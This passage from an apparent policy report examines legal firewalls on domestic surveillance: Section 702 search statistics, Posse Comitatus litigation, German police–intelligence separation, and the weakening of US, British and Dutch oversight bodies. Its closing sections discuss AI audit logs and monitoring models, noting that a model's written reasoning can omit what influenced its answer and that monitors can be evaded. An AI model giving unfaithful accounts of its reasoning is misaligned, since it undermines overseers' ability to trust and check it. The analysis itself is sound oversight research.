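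Burglars, a former officer and journalists revealed COINTELPRO, the Army's files, CHAOS and the DAS wiretapping. Formal checks sometimes worked, as when disclosure rules in criminal cases brought the watch lists to the Justice Department's attention, but they seldom informed the public. This reliance on leaks is the failure AI would most clearly worsen, because fewer people would need to know of an abuse. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. With 1,500 people, as in the Army's programme, exposure within a year is almost certain. With 15, the chance is about 14 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but SHAMROCK suggests that the number of people matters. The NSA's director, his deputy and one manager were responsible for it, and only two people held the manager's job between 1952 and 1975. Even the couriers did not know what the NSA took from the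 tapes.

Spyware also left traces on victims' phones, which allowed researchers to expose the European cases without access to government files. An AI system that searches records an agency already holds leaves no such traces, so discovery would depend even more on insiders and on the agency's own logs.

### Abuses that no inquiry found

Inquiries can describe only the abuses that somebody discovered. Even the Church Committee, with its unusual access, learned of some evidence by luck. It published its findings on SHAMROCK in November 1975, believing it had exhausted its sources. The following March, the Defense Department told it that the NSA had "discovered" a file kept by a junior employee, and in April the department reported nine more documents in the National Archives. The NSA had already destroyed other evidence. It destroyed its watch list reports from before the autumn of 1969 under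 its normal five-year rule, and all its records of the drug list within months of ending that work, because officials saw no point in keeping them.

The record left by official inquiries probably omits well-hidden programmes with few participants, which an agency using AI would most resemble. It also omits cases in which a lawyer or a judge stopped a plan early, because they left little to investigate, so it may make formal checks look weaker than they are. With these gaps, the record cannot show how common abuse was in any country. It is more reliable on how abuses lasted once they had begun, since much of that evidence comes from the agencies' own files and from officials who had no reason to make themselves look bad.

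## Court and compliance records of legal firewalls

After the Church Committee's revelations, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 so that agencies would need a court's permission to spy on people inside the United States. FISA and similar laws require records, so judges and auditors can sometimes count how often agencies break the rules. These counts are incomplete, but they are the closest thing to a record of how well legal firewalls work.

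### Soldiers as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Prosecutors have almost never brought a case under it. In practice it works through military lawyers, who advise commanders against unlawful missions, and through civil lawsuits.

The Posse Comitatus Act has wide gaps. It does not cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command, even when the federal government pays them, and several Republican governors sent such troops to Washington, DC, in 2025. Soldiers may also lend equipment to the police and pass on information from ordinary operations. Courts generally ask whether soldiers took part directly in policing, so an army that used AI to analyse drone footage and sent the results to the police might not violate the Act.

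The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating back to 1792. A state can ask for troops to put down an insurrection. The president can also send them uninvited if he considers that rebellion or obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He can do the same if violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state fails to protect them. Dwight Eisenhower used this power in 1957 to protect black students entering a school in Little Rock. But the Act does not define insurrection, sets no time limit on deployments and requires no vote in Congress.

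Donald Trump relied on a narrower law in June 2025, when protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles. It lets a president take command of a state's Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or a danger of either, or if he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces" (Somin, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, 2026). Against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes, Trump took command of 4,000 California Guard troops (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*, 2026). He also sent 700 Marines.

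In *Newsom v. Trump*, Judge Charles Breyer ruled within a week that the takeover was illegal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the takeover continue because it thought the third condition might apply. After a trial, Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the troops had also violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up perimeters, blocking traffic and controlling crowds. Their training material listed such tasks as forbidden, but commanders had received advice that a constitutional exception allowed some of them. Breyer found no such exception. The appeals court put his order on hold.

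In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused on 23 December 2025 to let Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago while the litigation continued. The majority read "regular forces" in the Guard law as probably meaning the full-time military. A president would then have to show that the military could lawfully try to enforce the law but would be unable to do so, and the government had not identified any legal authority for the military to try. The decision was provisional and did not address the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that the ruling could lead presidents to use the regular military more.

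Trump then withdrew the Guard from Chicago and Los Angeles. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Los Angeles takeover was probably illegal too. According to Somin, the judges held that courts can review such decisions and owe the president only limited deference, and they defined rebellion narrowly.

The courts enforced a limit, but the October ruling came more than 16 months after the troops arrived. By comparison, Yoon's martial law in Seoul lasted six hours. The courts also faced a president who withdrew the troops after losing and had not invoked the broader Insurrection Act in these cases.

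The administration has tried to avoid the Posse Comitatus Act on the Mexican border by declaring large areas to be "national defense areas" attached to military bases, where soldiers could detain people for trespassing. Cushing and Masnick describe this in *posse comitatus*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt. They also reported in September 2026 on a Justice Department memo that defends military arrests of migrants.

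### Foreign surveillance that reaches residents

To spy on someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. The court instead approves general procedures once a year, and American companies hand over the messages of targets the agencies choose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

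Agencies may not target US persons under Section 702, but they do receive messages that US persons exchange with targets. FBI staff can search their share of this material for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of targets, but it can also investigate and arrest people in the United States.

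The figures below come from ODNI and from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025).

| Year to November | FBI searches for US persons | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Staff already had to give a reason for each search, but could pick it from a menu |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One cyber investigation caused most of the rise; in the summer, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default |
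| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches about politicians and journalists, among others, began to need senior approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI introduced escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a new law required prior approval and a later audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The first full year under that law |

These are counts of search terms, not people. If one term in a batch of 50 concerned an American, the FBI counted all 50. The original count for 2021 was almost 3.4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* says that up to 1.9 million of those searches were meant to investigate victims of a single Russian hacking campaign.

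In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Many employees misunderstood the legal test, and a batch tool let one mistaken decision produce thousands of improper searches. The problems continued in 2020 and 2021. Staff ran improper batch searches on people arrested during the summer 2020 protests and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also ran improper searches on suspects in the Capitol attack and on members of Congress. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* puts the total at more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022.

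Changing a default setting seems to have reduced searches more than earlier training and guidance did. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some employees searched it without knowing. That summer the FBI reversed the default and began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. The number of searches in 2022 was 86 percent below even the 2020 figure, which the big cyber investigation had not inflated.

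The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, made many of the FBI's internal rules binding and added new ones. In the law's first year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches and found 127 improper, or 1.4 percent. Of those 127, 68 failed the legal test itself, including 37 that were typing errors and 18 that lacked a sufficient factual basis. *Section 702 By the Numbers*, a government fact sheet from March 2026, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent.

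That is a large improvement, but the rate covers only searches that the FBI recorded and labelled as concerning US persons. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff pick out people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages. The lawyers concluded that each use was a separate search, but the system had recorded none of them. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and restored it once these searches were recorded. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that the true number of searches may be much higher than the official one.

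The ban on political appointees approving sensitive searches also proved weaker than it sounds. Searches about politicians or journalists need the approval of the FBI deputy director. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and Trump ally who had not been an FBI employee, took that job in March 2025. The FBI classed him as a career official, so the ban did not apply to him. He declined an interview with the Office of the Inspector General, which still found no violation of the ban.

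On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued a classified opinion about the programme. Senator Ron Wyden told his colleagues in a letter that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). A speech in the Congressional Record (2026) cites press reports that the administration was appealing the ruling instead of fixing the problems. The Brennan Center argues that any abuses through these search tools are probably going undetected and unreported.

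The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review such opinions for release. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the deadline had passed. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Outsiders cannot tell how much the 98.9 percent figure leaves out until the opinion is public.

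### The 2026 expiry of Section 702

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years. When it came up for renewal in April 2026, members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes a late-night standoff that ended in a ten-day extension. Another attempt at a temporary extension failed in June because members of both parties opposed it, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June.

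Collection under Section 702 did not stop when the law expired. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals stay valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The law's expiry date gives legislators less leverage because surveillance can continue for nine months after it.

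In November intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law, and some supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sat. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the defence bill.

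### Police and intelligence services in Germany

Germany puts intelligence and police powers in separate organisations. The Nazi state had combined political spying with the power to arrest, most notoriously in the Gestapo. In April 1949 the Western Allies let the future West German government set up an office to gather information on subversion, provided it had no police authority. German law still bars the domestic intelligence service from arresting people, giving orders to the police or being part of a police body. A similar rule covers the foreign intelligence service.

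Germany's intelligence services can watch people early and on thin evidence because the services cannot act against those people. The police can use force, but they generally need a concrete danger or suspicion first. If data passed freely between them, the police could act on information they had no right to gather. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court therefore held that the police and intelligence services may exchange data for operational use only in exceptional cases, for an especially important public interest. In 2022 the court held that the police may receive such data only if they could have collected it themselves by comparably intrusive means.

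There are exceptions. Police and intelligence services share a counter-terrorism database. In 2013 the court accepted the database in principle but struck down some of its rules. Since 2004, about 40 federal and state agencies have also met at a joint counter-terrorism centre in Berlin, where each keeps its own powers.

Separation has had drawbacks in Germany, but sharing information has not always prevented attacks. The National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi cell, murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, and inquiries later criticised agencies for withholding information from one another. Yet officials had discussed Anis Amri repeatedly at the Berlin centre before he attacked a Christmas market in 2016. The German record shows that judges defend the boundary, but because it consists mostly of rulings on statutes, it does not show how often officials cross it.

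German protection also depends less on citizenship. In 2020 the court held that the constitution protects even foreigners abroad from Germany's foreign intelligence service. By contrast, a warrant rule for searches about US persons would not cover everyone living in the United States.

### Ways around the rules

Agencies can often buy data that they cannot demand. A 1986 law stops American phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them pass many records to other companies, which may then sell them. Brokers also get location data from phone apps. A report that the Director of National Intelligence declassified in 2023 warned that such data can be as sensitive as the results of targeted surveillance, and urged agencies to find out what they were buying. In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA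 acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections.

The FBI's search totals don't include these purchases, and a warrant rule limited to Section 702 would not cover them. Such a rule might encourage agencies to buy more. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November 2026 to close both gaps, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

Agencies can also get data from one another. In 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE asked the tax authority, the IRS, for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. It received about 47,000, which taxpayers had supplied for a different purpose. That November a federal judge found that the arrangement probably broke tax privacy law and blocked it, but the IRS had already handed over the data.

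A third method is to redefine the regulated act. Until 2016, Pentagon rules counted electronic data as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store messages without officially collecting them. From 2006, the surveillance court accepted that almost all Americans' phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. An appeals court rejected this interpretation in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection programme. Similarly, the FBI's use of its filter went unrecorded because nobody had classed it as a search.

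Congress can also widen the purposes for which surveillance is allowed. In 2024 it added drug trafficking, which had been the subject of one of the NSA's improper watch lists in the 1970s, to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court refused the first application under the new definition in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not fully reflect the higher standard for information about US persons. It approved a revised version in April.

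Governments can also use emergencies to get around legal firewalls. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders FISA required. He relied on his powers as commander-in-chief and on Congress's authorisation of military force. *The New York Times* exposed the programme in 2005, and Section 702 later gave much of it a statutory basis. When Section 702 was about to expire in June 2026, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

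### Why cheap analysis strains these rules

Most of these firewalls apply when an agency acquires data. The rules on what the agency may infer from data it already holds lawfully are looser, so cheap AI could let it learn far more about people without collecting more data.

Section 702 regulates searches, but FISA defines a search as the use of "terms" to retrieve stored communications. An analyst might ask a language model to read all the messages sent to a foreign target and list the writers who seem hostile to the government. The answer may contain hundreds of Americans' names even though the analyst entered none. It is unclear whether the rules on searches for US persons would apply, and software that checks only the words a user types would not prompt the analyst to get approval.

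The number of searches is another problem. An AI agent making one search a second would match the FBI's total for 2025 in about two hours. If staff or software ran as many searches as in 2021, even the 1.4 percent error rate found after the 2024 reforms would mean about 41,000 improper searches a year. At that volume, human auditors could no longer review every search. The FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies when the Office of the Inspector General reviewed it, and the 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search only until April 2026.

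Some courts have begun to treat analyzing data as an intrusion in itself. Germany's constitutional court has done so for automated police analysis. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes an American terrorism case in which an appeals court held in 2019 that searching stored messages can raise a Fourth Amendment question separate from their collection. A trial judge later ruled that some of the searches had needed a warrant, but did not exclude the evidence. If other courts follow, officials might need a warrant to ask an AI system certain questions, whatever the source of the data.

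Software can also enforce the rules. The FBI's main system blocks a Section 702 search if the user says its only purpose is to find evidence of a crime. The FBI has also developed a tool that checks a proposed search against past violations and warns of likely problems. Both rely partly on users describing their purpose honestly, so they are better at preventing mistakes than deliberate abuse.

### The cost of separation

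Intelligence officials reply that firewalls can lead to deaths, and often cite the "wall" between American intelligence and criminal investigators before 2001. FISA orders do not require evidence of a crime. Courts worried that prosecutors would use them to avoid the stricter rules for criminal wiretaps, so they required foreign intelligence to be the primary purpose of the surveillance. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for contacts between the two kinds of investigator, and many FBI agents came to think the procedures were stricter than they were.

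In late August 2001 the FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States. A criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search, but FBI headquarters told him the wall prevented it. He replied by email that someday someone would die. Two weeks later Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that headquarters had misunderstood the rules and that the investigator could lawfully have joined the search. The wall does not explain why the CIA, which learned in early 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa, did not put him on a watch list until August 2001.

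The wall discouraged lawful cooperation without reliably preventing unlawful sharing. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 FISA applications, some of which concealed improper sharing with criminal investigators. In October 2001 Congress replaced the primary purpose test with one requiring only "a significant purpose", and a review court upheld the change the following year.

The problems with the wall count more against confusing rules than against separation itself, but clear rules can also have drawbacks. Several officials told the Office of the Inspector General that the steep fall in FBI searches could cause agents to miss threats. They mentioned the paperwork and the fear of "FISA jail", their colleagues' name for the penalties. None of the interviewed employees who ran searches said they were personally reluctant to run them, and nobody has studied what the FBI may have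 missed.

ODNI's figures give some idea of how a warrant requirement would limit FBI searches. Of the 7,413 search terms that the FBI used in the year to November 2025, at least 3,934 concerned people already under FBI investigation, for whom agents would have the best chance of getting a warrant. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a hacking victim, who could often consent. If those groups do not overlap, about 2,700 terms remain, a little over a third. A warrant requirement would probably stop many of those searches, which are also the ones with the least justification in the published figures.

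## Whether overseers can see how classified AI is used

The FBI's compliance figures exist because Congress required the bureau to record its searches and Justice Department lawyers to read the records. Few such rules cover AI. Forethought notes that the United States does not specifically regulate general-purpose AI in its military. To learn how an agency uses a model, outsiders therefore depend on overseers whose powers mostly predate the technology.

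### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and to complain, then respond to complaints. Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because most of what a patrol inspects turns out to be in order, while a legislator who answers a complaint gets credit for it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that alarms make headlines and routine monitoring wins members few votes.

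Oversight that relies on complaints works only if someone knows about the harm. People know when an agency refuses them a pension, but journalists usually don't know when an agency has read their messages. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. Insiders who do know may go to prison if they tell the press. Under secrecy, oversight therefore depends mainly on legislators looking for abuses themselves, which is the kind of oversight they have the least incentive to carry out.

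AI also makes patrols harder, at least for human inspectors. Suppose an agency runs a million AI searches a year and aims 100 of them at the government's critics. An inspector who reads 1,000 searches at random has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of those 100.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, summarizes her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* in a Just Security article of the same name. She argues that classified AI is one black box inside another. The outer box is classification, which hides what agencies do from the public and often from Congress. The inner box is the AI system, since even its users often cannot tell why it made a recommendation.

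The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, describes the consequences. A government lawyer may be unable to find out whether a contractor trained a model on data that the government collected without a required warrant. Engineers decide what a system should prioritise, which gives them power that lawyers and policymakers used to have. Outsiders already struggle to learn whether the CIA or the Pentagon carried out a particular drone strike, and AI adds developers and contractors to those who might be responsible for an error. Deeks also points out that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misdescribed the NSA's surveillance systems, which were simpler than AI, to the surveillance court because it had not understood them.

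When a government uses security AI on its own people, secrecy about how the AI is used is probably a bigger problem for overseers than the opacity of the model. An overseer who learns that an official asked a model to list likely protest organisers does not need to know how the model ranked them to see that the request was improper. The model's opacity matters more when nobody made an improper request. For example, a system that looks for foreign influence might have picked up from its training data a tendency to flag people who attend protests.

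Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to report operations to Congress. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. Patel (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, doubts in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that this model suits AI. Covert operations are separate events, but an AI system in a command centre may run all day, so Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions should be reported. A 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to list their national security AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety, and Patel also proposes releasing unclassified summaries of those lists.

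### American watchdogs after the removals of 2025

Most large American agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read the agency's records and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general cannot order an agency to change anything. The defense secretary can block an investigation by his department's inspector general on national security grounds, though he has to tell Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of the FBI's efforts to adopt AI. It found that suppliers did not always tell the bureau which products contained AI.

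Donald Trump fired 17 inspectors general shortly after he took office in January 2025, and eight of them sued. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. According to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. CBS News reported that Trump had by then nominated replacements at five agencies.

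The inspectors general's offices kept working, and the Justice Department's office published its review of FBI searches a month after the ruling. But inspectors general now know that a president can dismiss them unlawfully and keep them out of office.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was in an even weaker position. It is meant to have five members from both parties, who can read classified files and advise the government on counterterrorism programmes. In early 2025 Trump fired two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, around the time the Democratic chair was due to leave, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, and The Record reported that without one it could not open or close projects. Its staff could continue only work that the full board had already approved.

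A judge ordered the two members reinstated in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that Congress may not stop a president from firing FTC commissioners at will, because they exercise executive power by issuing regulations and suing companies.

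The privacy board does neither of those things, so its former members can argue that the ruling should not apply to them. But the law that set up the board does not expressly limit the president's power to remove its members. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the former members.

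The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to limit a president's control of agencies, since an agency without a quorum cannot act. But a quorum rule helps the president when the agency is a watchdog, because the president can stop new investigations by removing enough members to leave it without a quorum.

Williams has insisted that the board is still "open for business" and pointed out that it had lacked a quorum before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. In April 2026, its staff published a report on Section 702 that largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the angry response from civil liberties groups, who said that a single Republican member could not provide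 independent oversight. But the staff later criticised the FBI in a report on how it ranks domestic terrorism threats. The board reported on airport facial recognition in 2025, but PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists no later report on AI.

The intelligence committees of the House and Senate have stronger legal powers. They can issue subpoenas and help set agencies' budgets. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed", though he may limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders. In practice, the committees often depend on the agencies for access. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners, they had to read the files on computers that the agency provided. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate in 2014 that the CIA had secretly removed about 920 documents from that system. The agency's inspector general later found that five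 CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's side of the system.

Parties can also replace their leaders on the committees. In January 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner as chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said that Johnson had mentioned concerns from Trump's circle, but Johnson said the decision was his own. Even when a committee's leaders from both parties agree, the administration may not do what they ask. The Congressional Research Service records that Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Republican and Democrat, asked the administration in spring 2026 to finish reviewing the surveillance court's critical opinion for release. The administration still missed the legal deadline.

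### Approval and inspection in Britain and the Netherlands

Under a 2016 law, British agencies need a warrant for their most intrusive surveillance. A minister signs it, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases, the commissioner decides within three working days. There are more than a dozen commissioners, all current or former senior judges. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies afterwards, and its technology panel has published guidance on judging whether a use of AI is proportionate.

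The judges rely on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, disclosed serious failures to control how it stored and deleted surveillance data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the failures had gone on since late 2014. During that time, commissioners had approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 was following the rules.

In 2024, Parliament relaxed prior approval for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, including some that agencies use to train AI. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category of such data, and the agency may then add datasets within it without returning to a judge each time.

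The Netherlands divides oversight between two bodies. Since 2018 a three-member board, the TIB, has decided whether ministers acted lawfully in approving hacking, wiretaps and other intrusive methods. Two members must have experience as judges, and the third is usually a technical expert. If the TIB objects, the operation cannot start. The other body, the CTIVD, reviews what the intelligence services do and has direct access to their systems. In 2022 it reported that commercial tools for searching huge collections of public and leaked data were more intrusive than lawmakers had anticipated. The same year, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets.

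The Dutch government considered advance approval too slow for operations against foreign hackers. A temporary law in force since July 2024 moves some checks from the TIB, which approves operations in advance, to the CTIVD, which can stop them while they are under way. The TIB's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 over the plan. Faster, AI-run operations would strengthen the government's argument for moving other checks from before an operation to during it.

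| Body | When it acts | Can it stop an operation? | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Mostly afterwards | No | The president, with notice and reasons to Congress |
| US privacy board | Mostly afterwards | No | The president, unless the courts rule otherwise |
| US intelligence committees | Mostly afterwards | Only indirectly, through laws and budgets | Party leaders in Congress |
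| British judicial commissioners | Before and afterwards | Yes, by refusing a warrant | Both houses of Parliament, with narrow exceptions |
| Dutch TIB | Before | Yes | The government, on limited legal grounds |
| Dutch CTIVD | During and afterwards | In some cases | The government, on limited legal grounds |

### Who would control the new safeguards

Forethought makes four proposals for American oversight of government AI. It doesn't say who would control each one, though much of their value depends on that.

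The first proposal would treat full logs of government AI use as federal records, which agencies may not destroy without permission from the National Archives. Under the usual rules, each agency would keep its own logs, and its administrators could turn logging off. The president can also dismiss the head of the Archives, as Trump did in February 2025. A different law covers the president's own papers, and Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported on the White House's attempt to do away with that law.

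Keeping a second copy of the log outside the executive would be safer. If the contents are too secret for that, software can calculate a short code from each entry and the code before it, so that changing or deleting an entry alters every later code. A court that held only the codes could detect tampering without storing any secrets. Engineers could also build the AI system to answer only after the request is saved in the log.

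Overseers cannot review activity that never reaches the log. Justice Department lawyers check the FBI's search logs every week and can see the search term, the date, the analyst and the written reason. Yet PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) found that the FBI had a filter, dating from 2014, whose use was not recorded, and that nobody can now establish how often staff used it. PCLOB considered the privacy risk small because the filter nearly always narrowed messages that the analyst had already retrieved. An AI log should store complete requests and answers so that auditors can find problems that the log's designers did not anticipate.

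If the executive refused to hand over the logs, Congress could issue a subpoena and sue, but that is slow. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Donald McGahn, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Congress might put more pressure on the agency by refusing to fund the AI system for the next year, if a majority were willing.

The second proposal, software that reports suspicious activity to a court or committee, could easily produce more reports than the recipient could read. If agencies ran ten million AI tasks a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would send 1,000 false alarms daily. The surveillance court has 11 judges, who also hear cases elsewhere. If an agency set the software's thresholds, it could reduce the number of reports, but it could also keep the software from reporting activity it wanted to hide. The recipient should therefore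 set the thresholds and test the software with planted examples. The software should also send a regular signal, so that the recipient would notice if someone disconnected it.

If a court lost its monitoring signal, it could refuse its next approval, which a committee could not do. But the surveillance court approves only certain kinds of surveillance, so it could not use this power over army drones or data that agencies buy. Cost is another obstacle. A 2025 government study concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring of its Section 702 searches within a year.

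The executive can also narrow the access that Congress gives itself. The 2024 surveillance law lets some members of Congress attend the surveillance court's hearings. According to PCLOB, the Justice Department's rules bar these members from taking notes, restrict what they may tell colleagues and exclude them from parts of the proceedings.

The third proposal would make it easier for national security staff to report abuses to Congress. An intelligence employee now generally has to go through an inspector general. The inspector general sends credible complaints to the agency's head, who forwards them to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 an employee complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president. The acting director of national intelligence, on Justice Department advice, withheld the complaint from the committees until late September. The committees knew it existed only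 because the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had told them, and Trump fired him in April 2020.

Direct disclosure to the committees would remove those two steps, so no agency could intercept the complaint. An agency could still punish the employee by withdrawing their security clearance, a decision that courts rarely review. Full AI logs could prove that a complaint was true, but they could also help an agency identify who had looked at the evidence.

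The fourth proposal is to give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine national security AI. The GAO published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. It is the best protected of the American bodies because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them, so the ruling on the FTC should not affect it. The GAO can sue agencies for records, but not for those about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The FBI labelled even COINTELPRO counterintelligence. Congress would also need to narrow that exception, because more auditors would not help if a president could use it to deny them records.

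### Whether AI is easier to audit than people

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, since they "think out loud" and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. If 10,000 analysts each exchanged 100,000 tokens a day with a model, a second model could read all of it for $100 a day, at 10 cents per million tokens. An inspector would no longer have to rely on a small sample, though people would still have to check whatever the second model flagged.

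Auditors may still be able to review how an agency uses AI when its contract forbids the supplier to keep data, because the agency can store the records itself. But the only record then belongs to the organisation under investigation, and the supplier cannot notice a pattern of abuse or produce evidence for a court. There are good reasons to forbid suppliers to keep data, since an intelligence service's questions would be valuable to foreign spies and would give a company that stored them leverage over the government. A public body outside the executive would be a better place than the supplier to keep a second copy.

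The records may also be less informative than they look. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and a second model from the same company may miss the same things. Logs cannot establish what an official intended, which was the problem South Korean prosecutors faced.

An official could also avoid the log. Anyone can download capable AI models and run them on a private computer, so an official who wanted a list of the government's opponents could copy the data and analyse it there. Auditors would then find nothing in the official AI system's records, and would have to rely on the database having recorded who copied the data.

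## AI systems already used at home by security agencies

The public knows more about AI in policing and immigration enforcement than in intelligence work, because officers use it on people in the street and sometimes have to defend it in open court. Two cases are especially well documented. American immigration agencies expanded their use of face recognition from the border into cities, where agents have used it on citizens as well as migrants. In Germany, state police forces bought software that searches across their databases, and the Federal Constitutional Court limited how they can use it.

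### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the border. Biometric Update cites a count of more than 25 DHS uses of AI to capture or recognise faces, 22 of them at ICE and CBP.

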